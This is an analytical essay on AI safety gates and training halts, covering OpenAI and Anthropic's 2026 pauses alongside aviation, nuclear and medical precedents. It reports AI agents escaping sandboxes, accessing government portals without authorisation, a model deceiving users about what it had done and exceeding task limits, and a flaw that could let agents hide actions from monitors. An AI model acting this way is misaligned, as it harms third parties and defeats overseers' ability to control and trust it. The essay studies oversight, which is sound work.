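According to OpenAI's incident report, the safety case for this run relied on two assumptions: the network restrictions would keep the model off the live internet, and if it got through anyway, the monitors would notice. The first assumption was wrong. The second was partly right, since monitoring detected this incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. If the alert had received top priority, the August rule would have required a pause within about 45 minutes of the contact. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*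 (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found that other agents had also reached outside services. Its monitors had rated some of these cases as less serious than they were. The company had also misread some alerts because it assumed that an agent had not reached outside services if it failed to find what it was looking for. Staff at Hamilton made much the same mistake with the Therac-25 when they trusted a display that showed "no dose".

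After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set two conditions for restarting: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming. These were clearer than the conditions in August, and OpenAI stated them before it restarted. The second was still a weak acceptance criterion, because a company can complete red-teaming whatever it finds. A better criterion would have specified a result, such as two separate teams failing to get out in a week.

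OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised what the agent did, and planned a new run with further alignment measures. Abandoning the model was cautious, since a penalty does not guarantee that a model has unlearned the behaviour. It also meant losing whatever else the model had learned in that run.

### Eleven days to a restart

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It explained the decision in a post on 23 October, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in that headline are counted from the incident, when OpenAI stopped one run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the wider halt came on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other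 incidents involving government websites. If that is right, most of the paused work stopped for about six days.

To test the repairs, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The company fixed these and reported the software flaws to the programs' maintainers. One flaw was in a compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026). OpenAI also added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent the type of contact that had occurred in September, and barred frontier training runs from accessing the live internet.

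Finding new weaknesses shows that the red team was trying. It also shows that the system had more weaknesses than OpenAI believed when it restarted training in August. A standard way to estimate how many are left is to compare what two teams find when they work separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same weaknesses, which is likely if the members of both teams are all copies of OpenAI's own models.

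OpenAI said only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would detect. The safety of training with such routes open depends on how quickly someone stops the run after an alert, which was the part of the system that had performed worst in September.

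OpenAI was also still searching its records for earlier incidents when it restarted. In one, on 18 June, an agent got into an Australian government portal for medical services without authorisation. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had accessed no individuals' personal data. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Southern Nuclear also resumed work at Vogtle before it knew the full extent of the faults there, but the reactor held no fuel.

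### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was paused, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its next model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

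The company told the newspaper that this was separate from the training pause. It hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and use the results in later versions of GPT-6.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and praised its tendency to stay within the limits of its task. Its successor was worse at this. A developer therefore can't assume an old model's results hold for a new one, even when the two have the same name and are only weeks apart. For the same reason, the FDA asks makers of medical AI to compare versions.

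### Safety cases before a training run

By mid-September OpenAI was preparing safety cases before certain reinforcement-learning runs that it expected to make a model significantly more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post quoted in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* that earlier rules had concentrated on finished models and that the company now had to look at what happens during development.

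On 29 September, with its most capable models still paused, OpenAI published guidelines for such cases, which IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* summarises. A team that wants to start a frontier reinforcement-learning run should first submit a written safety case. Several senior people, such as a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should then review it, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews.

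Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which lets the company's leadership reject the safety group's advice. But three vetoes add little if all three reviewers rely on the same wrong statement. According to the September safety case, the model could not reach the internet, and anyone who believed that had no reason to object. It would help if someone outside the team wrote down the strongest objection to the run, because they would have to ask what happens if the network restrictions fail.

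The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' technical recommendations. Developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them. They should set limits on how far a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block any run that exceeds them. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions from the monitors. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade other models.

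Another rule is that if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. That is a sensible protection in case the engineer is asleep, but it would not have helped on 20 September, when a person responded within three minutes and the run continued for more than two hours. To cover that case, the rule would have to pause the run when the alert arrives and require a person to justify restarting it. This would cause more false stops, but pausing a training run for half an hour does much less harm than a similar pause in a hospital.

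OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. (The section "What carries over to AI deployment" discusses whether they suit AI at all.) The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or its release.

### Reviews between the stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers those later stages. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

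OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and allows no live internet access during frontier training. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work and can give it access to the internet, company messages and code. The sandbox provides less protection at this stage, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. The final review takes place before customers get access. At each stage, the company considers the model's abilities, what it can access and whether the combined protections are enough.

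These gates are serial in the sense used in "Serial gates and parallel checks", and each comes at the point where the model gains new access. If the reviewers apply them strictly, a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its task would fail before it reached employees' messages and code, and well before it reached the public. The account is less definite about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, which apparently leaves OpenAI free to make some of them at a lower level. At Hinkley Point C, the company's own rules specify which hold points need the board's approval and which need only a director's.

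The November account also describes a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, as IT之家 reports. It works in the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. That should prevent a repeat of the failed kill switch. However, the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the command, and in September much of the delay probably came from deciding to give it.

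On 1 December, OpenAI proposed common standards for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the proposal. A company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

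Such a standard would replace the company's own guess about which runs are "significant" with a measurement. OpenAI wants to base it partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. That gap is serious because OpenAI's halts were largely about reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve such reasoning. The company would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations. Outsiders can't verify the figures it has published so far, because they come from its internal code.

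### What the halts cost

OpenAI says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not said how much money it spent. It has stated the length of two training pauses, which total 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Neither pause covered all training, and the hold on the largest run lasted longer than the first pause.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. A test that uses 1,000 hours of processor time would need about 200 more for the monitors. This is a small burden compared with the harm from an attack on another company, but it grows with every new use, and a team with a deadline will see it as capacity it could have used for research.

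OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems. In ChatGPT, users may have to review an action before the task continues. In software that connects directly to the model, the task stops. The company also says that the new reviews slow its releases and that pausing training hurt its competitive position. It says it paused without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards, a problem that "Anthropic's promise to pause and the cost of stopping alone" discusses.

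### Did the gates work?

Thezvi, who often criticises AI companies, praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and for being open about it. There is a good case for his view, because no regulator ordered any of the halts and the company told the public about them. In August OpenAI restricted Astra as soon as it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. In September a model failed its tests and did not go on sale.

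Those two decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI has working gates, because in both the company ran a test and acted before the model could do damage outside. The halts in July and after 20 September were emergency stops, made after agents had got out. In September, they got out during a run that had a safety case. An emergency stop limits the harm, but it also means an earlier check missed something. Kahn reported that OpenAI's upgrades after July had proved insufficient.

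GPT-6.1 Astra was also fairly easy to give up, because OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to do so. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users, and its predecessor was less than a month old. The gate will be harder to enforce when customers want a model that the safety reviewers would hold back.

Almost all the evidence that OpenAI was ready to restart comes from OpenAI. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined its internal safeguards in a pilot review and reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings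 it could share, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The same article reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had pushed for more outside scrutiny. The company says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dispute matters for the new rules because a veto is useful only if the people who hold it feel safe using it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then left, also thinks the main problem is culture. He argues that AI companies need redundant protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

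On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments will examine the models and safeguards used in training and inside the company, alongside OpenAI's own safety cases. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of the access "at employee level" that Altman promised in September.

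The agreements came more than six weeks after the October restart, too late to affect it. They would be most useful if OpenAI let one of the assessors repeat the failed test on the repaired system before the next restart. OpenAI expects another restart, since it said in September that it would probably have to "hit pause" again.

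## Anthropic's promise to pause and the cost of stopping alone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It made this rule before it needed one, whereas OpenAI worked out many of its conditions for restarting after it had stopped. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the rule with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Its main reason was that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead.

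### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. A model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon would need ASL-3, which requires better protection against theft and misuse. In the policy's first version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety level those models required.

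The promise was never quite unconditional. The first version allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI development threatened catastrophe. In a footnote to the second, of October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Both exceptions applied only if somebody else behaved dangerously first. Otherwise Anthropic had to stop even if its competitors carried on.

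On 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model did. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. The decision was a good example of treating doubt as a failed check. It caused Anthropic little difficulty, because the safeguards were ready and the model went on sale the same day. As far as is publicly known, the old rule never forced Anthropic to stop a model.

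Eight days before that launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. Anthropic may well be right, but it can't expect outsiders to take its reason on trust when it changed the standard about a week before having to meet it.

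The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. These changes affected the gate most.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic argues that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance |
| October 2024 | It reassesses a model after six months of accumulated improvements, instead of three |
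| March 2025 | It drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The commitment to delay depends on competitors |
| April 2026 | A group of trustees may demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports |

Most of these changes gave Anthropic more discretion. There were good technical reasons for some of them, since a test written in 2023 could easily miss a danger that appeared in 2025. The April change instead gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to guard its public mission.

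### What would trigger a stop now

Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic commits to delay its work in only two situations, both involving a *highly capable* model. The term applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

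| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
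| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the first situation, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rival's progress can therefore end the delay even if Anthropic still can't show that its model is safe.

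Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one of the rivals is careless. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. This is probably the most dangerous plausible case. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover, but this is an intention with no acceptance criterion. For the danger that prompted ASL-3, help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong, but no longer promises to stop if they fall short.

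The new policy also requires two kinds of document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for improving safeguards, though Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments". A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it determines that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its staff can keep using the model in the meantime, so this is a parallel check as described in "Serial gates and parallel checks".

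The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too. This is a sensible safeguard because the argument is so convenient. An outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company doesn't yet have to wait for their review before deciding.

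### A gate that its owner can rewrite

Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. If careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It has also found lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer would have to make.

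In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. A safety gate is valuable because it still applies when its requirements are hard to meet. If its owner can change it at that point, it stops only work the owner would have stopped anyway.

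GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to a promise that a company won't keep. This is a good argument for publishing the change, because people plan around false promises, but it doesn't show that the new commitments are strong enough.

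Other industries also change their gates. The NRC approved amendments that shortened Vogtle's list of criteria, but Southern Nuclear had to ask an agency that earned nothing from the reactor. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which has no veto over the policy. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can usually object only after the decision has been made. The critics are right that the 2023 promise was not a reliable gate, because Anthropic had the power to change it, whether or not it ever did.

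### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic stopped some of its work in July 2026, although none of the situations in its policy covers an accident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. A configuration mistake had left the test environment, which belonged to an outside company, connected to the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking so that the tests would measure their full ability. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

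| Work | Pause | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside evaluators | From 23 July | No date announced for resuming |
| Anthropic's own tests of unreleased models | Brief | Running again with new measures |
| Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly resumed, with some high-risk environments still paused |

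A reinforcement-learning *environment* is a set of tasks with the tools a model may use to solve them. According to OODA Loop's summary, the environments still on hold had to wait for a manual review or better monitoring tools. Restarting environments one by one is better than restarting them all on the same date, because a harmless maths exercise doesn't have to wait until someone fixes a hacking task.

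ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that testing was about to restart under new rules for outside testers, while Gizmodo found no date for lifting the pause on external evaluations. Both accounts can be true if ITPro was describing a plan, since only the in-house tests had already resumed. Anthropic was also planning an independent review by METR.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found the three incidents by going through 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. If every run carried the same risk, a thousand ordinary tests before release would have had only a 2% chance of revealing the problem. But the risk was far from equal, because a model could reach outside systems only where the isolation had failed. Recreating that failure on purpose finds the behaviour much faster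 than running more ordinary tests.

Anthropic has since done roughly this. It admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and added a hacking exercise with a deliberate configuration mistake and no permitted solution, so a model that respects its limits should give up. The exercise addresses the fault that came to light in the summer, though Anthropic says it is still difficult to find the most worrying behaviour before release.

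The halts took up staff time as well as training time. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April, which it said took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company had put off its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November until at least January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

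This pause is closer to a gate than the summer pauses were, because Anthropic stopped before the expensive stage began. But the passage announcing it, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), refers only to an undefined "higher standard". A commenter there asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An outside evaluator who could see the training schedule would be better placed to settle the question.

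Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, planned to add more than 100, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei described these voluntary steps as experiments and did not commit to them permanently.

### The competition argument

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each can stop for a few weeks to improve its safeguards. Stopping costs a company 1 in delayed work. If only one stops, it also loses business worth 5 to the other. Each company that stops makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 3 to both of them because an accident would hurt the whole industry. (The numbers are invented.)

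| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −3, B gets 8 |
| A continues | A gets 8, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 3 more by continuing than by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 0, though both would get 5 if they stopped together. A penalty of more than 3 for continuing would make stopping the better choice for each, provided that someone could detect a company that secretly continued.

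Without a penalty, a company should stop alone only if the safety benefit to itself is greater than the combined loss from delay and lost business, which is 6 here. This is more likely when its own model is the immediate danger, because the company would face the lawsuits and the damage to its reputation. Perhaps this is why OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone in the summer of 2026, although neither should have according to the table.

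How much a company loses by stopping also depends on how long it stops. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Still, after its summer pauses, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, the largest on record. Short halts seem manageable, at least for a company in that position.

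RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, makes a different case against stopping alone, based on who will build the most powerful systems. He imagines an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic builds them quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those figures, giving up would make a good outcome less likely. But a short delay that raised Anthropic's chance of success from 80% to 83% would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead to a rival stayed below about 13%.

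The 60% figure is the weaker part of his argument. Companies can't all be 20 points safer than their rivals, but if every company believes it is, each has the same reason to keep going.

Amodei also thinks good practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Those companies, he says, then almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race to build superintelligence, and that its best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate".

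### Who could stop whom

Several proposals would let companies slow down together. They differ most in whether anyone gains the power to stop a company that refuses.

| Proposal | Who could stop a company | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company | Nobody, though they could report what they see | How much access they get |
| The White House accord | Only the company itself | What happens to a company that ignores it |
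| A joint standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes its standards binding | Its members and powers |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Nobody named | The limits, who judges them and who enforces them |
| Amodei's proposed law | Regulators | The limits, and whether Congress will pass it |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explained why he now wanted to slow down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed embedded evaluators at every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

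Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and has begun working with them. They are supposed to have access much like an employee's, check whether the company follows its safety rules and report incidents. Thezvi argues that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has not delivered the full access it promised, partly because it has trade secrets to protect. Even so, evaluators inside competing companies could make Anthropic's own policy more useful, because its second commitment to delay requires strong evidence about every competitor's precautions, and an insider's report would be far better evidence than a press release. But a single competitor that keeps evaluators out could prevent the commitment from applying.

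The common limits are harder to achieve. Amodei says some forms of coordination raise legal problems and need government support. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law, whatever their motives.

The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Companies that follow it will have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so if an auditor found that a company should stop, only the company could act on the finding. In the payoff table, signing changes nothing unless breaking the accord lowers a company's payoff by more than 3 through lost customers or reputation.

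A joint standards body could help define what companies have to prove. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards would provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The aviation body RTCA does similar work for aircraft software, but the FAA decides whether an aircraft may fly. The plan for a joint AI body doesn't yet seem to include an equivalent of the FAA, and whether it could even expel a member is unclear.

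OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability thresholds on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, according to InfoCom. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company also argues for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned system might become too hard for people to understand or control. OpenAI accepts that applying such standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but doesn't say who would make those judgments. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

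Of these proposals, only Amodei's outline for a law would let an outsider stop a company. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, so someone would have to decide which research counts. A company in a hurry would have good reason to describe as much of its research as possible as safety work.

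## What the cases share and where they differ

Amodei's proposed law would give an outsider the power to stop AI companies, a power outsiders already have over aircraft makers and reactor builders. The table compares the main halt or gate in each of the seven cases and leaves out side examples such as the door plug and the infusion pump.

| Case | Who set the criteria, and when | Who could stop the work | What led to the stop | Release with items open? | Who checked the repair | Length |
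|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounding | The FAA, during the stop | The FAA and foreign regulators | A second crash | Yes, one further safeguard came later | FAA pilots, outside advisers, foreign authorities | 616 days in the US |
| Vogtle Unit 3 | The NRC, in the 2012 licence | Southern Nuclear, and the NRC at fuel loading | Condition reports on cables | Yes for construction, no for fuel loading | Company inspectors, then the NRC | From 18 March 2021 to June at the latest |
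| Hinkley Point C vessel | NNB GenCo, nine months before its panel met | NNB GenCo and ONR | None, a planned hold | Yes, 23 items | Company reviewers, then ONR | No emergency stop |
| Therac-25 | AECL and the FDA, after the accidents | Hospitals, while the FDA could only ask | The sixth overdose | Yes, and urgent patients were exempt | AECL, with the FDA reading its documents | About six months in 1987 |
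| AI medical devices | The company, with FDA agreement, before sale | The company, or the FDA afterwards | A failed test under the plan | No | The company | Until a version passes, with the old one in use |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, mostly after stopping | OpenAI | The July attack, then a September alert | Yes, one workload at a time | OpenAI | Two weeks, then 11 days |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in its policy and after the summer incidents | Anthropic | Three incidents found in test records | Yes, one environment at a time | Anthropic, with a METR review planned | Several weeks for most of the training |

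The last column is a poor guide to strictness. OpenAI could close a gap in a network within days, whereas Boeing had to redesign software and airlines had to rewire hundreds of aircraft.

Who checked the repair matters more. In all three emergency stops that involved a regulator, the regulator found a fault or weakness that the company had missed. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses at OpenAI, but they reported them three weeks after training had restarted. Outside reviewers seem to find a problem nearly every time, so their reviews are most useful before the restart.

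### How the gates failed

At Boeing, Vogtle and AECL, people knew about a fault or had caused it, but no usable record of it reached anyone who could have stopped the work. A factory therefore has to get its workers to record faults. AI companies' systems record almost everything automatically, so those companies need a person or program to read the records and understand them. Anthropic held the evidence of its three incidents in its test records before its staff searched them and recognised it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that an agent had entered an Australian government portal.

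Criteria also missed the real hazard, so a person could honestly report a pass. The worst cabinets at Vogtle were outside the 398 criteria, the hospital in Tyler tested calibration when the fault was in the software, and OpenAI's September safety case took the network restrictions for granted. The exceptions are OpenAI's later test of Astra, which recreated the situation behind the July attack, and the FAA's growing list of repairs for the MAX. Both came after a disaster or something close to one. People understand a hazard best at that point, but the company is also most eager to resume, and a pass mark is easiest to bargain over. Criteria written years ahead are harder to weaken but more likely to miss something, so a good gate probably needs some criteria written in advance and some written after such an event.

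AECL, Southern Nuclear and OpenAI all resumed work before they knew the full cause or extent of a problem. Resuming was defensible only where a new safeguard worked regardless of the cause, like the beam cut-off in AECL's final plan.

Most of the gates could open with items unfinished. The exceptions were fuel loading at Vogtle and updates to AI medical devices, where the company and the regulator had settled the criteria long in advance. In the other cases, someone had to keep pressing for the unfinished items to be completed. The Space Shuttle is a well-documented example of what happens when the person who should press for this can also grant waivers.

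### The launch constraint on the Space Shuttle

NASA launched the Shuttle with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. *Field joints* connected the segments, and another joint connected the nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. On 28 January 1986, a field joint on the right booster leaked burning gas, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

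The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the history of the O-ring seals. Engineers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it eroded one on the second flight, in 1981. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. The Shuttle's rules required a backup for such a part, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

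Thiokol and NASA then relied on a calculation that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a primary ring. A ring had sealed in a laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, on flight 51-B, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but gas eroded it too.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July by imposing a *launch constraint*. Under a Marshall definition from 1980, a serious open problem counted as a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on the flight. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for the next six flights. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting data at the flight readiness review to show that the latest damage was within past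 experience. The constraint therefore required an explanation before each launch but no repair. The nozzle seals showed erosion or signs of heat on five of those six flights.

The written record was confused from the start. According to a Rogers Commission hearing transcript, the problem report cited a leak test as the reason the erosion was "not considered a constraint to 51F", although 51-F was the first flight that the constraint covered.

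In that test, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure to 200. But the air could blow holes in the putty, and in flight, jets of hot gas came through those holes. When the pressure in the nozzle test rose from 50 to 100 pounds, the share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, it reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could cause the damage, but kept it because it confirmed that the primary ring could seal.

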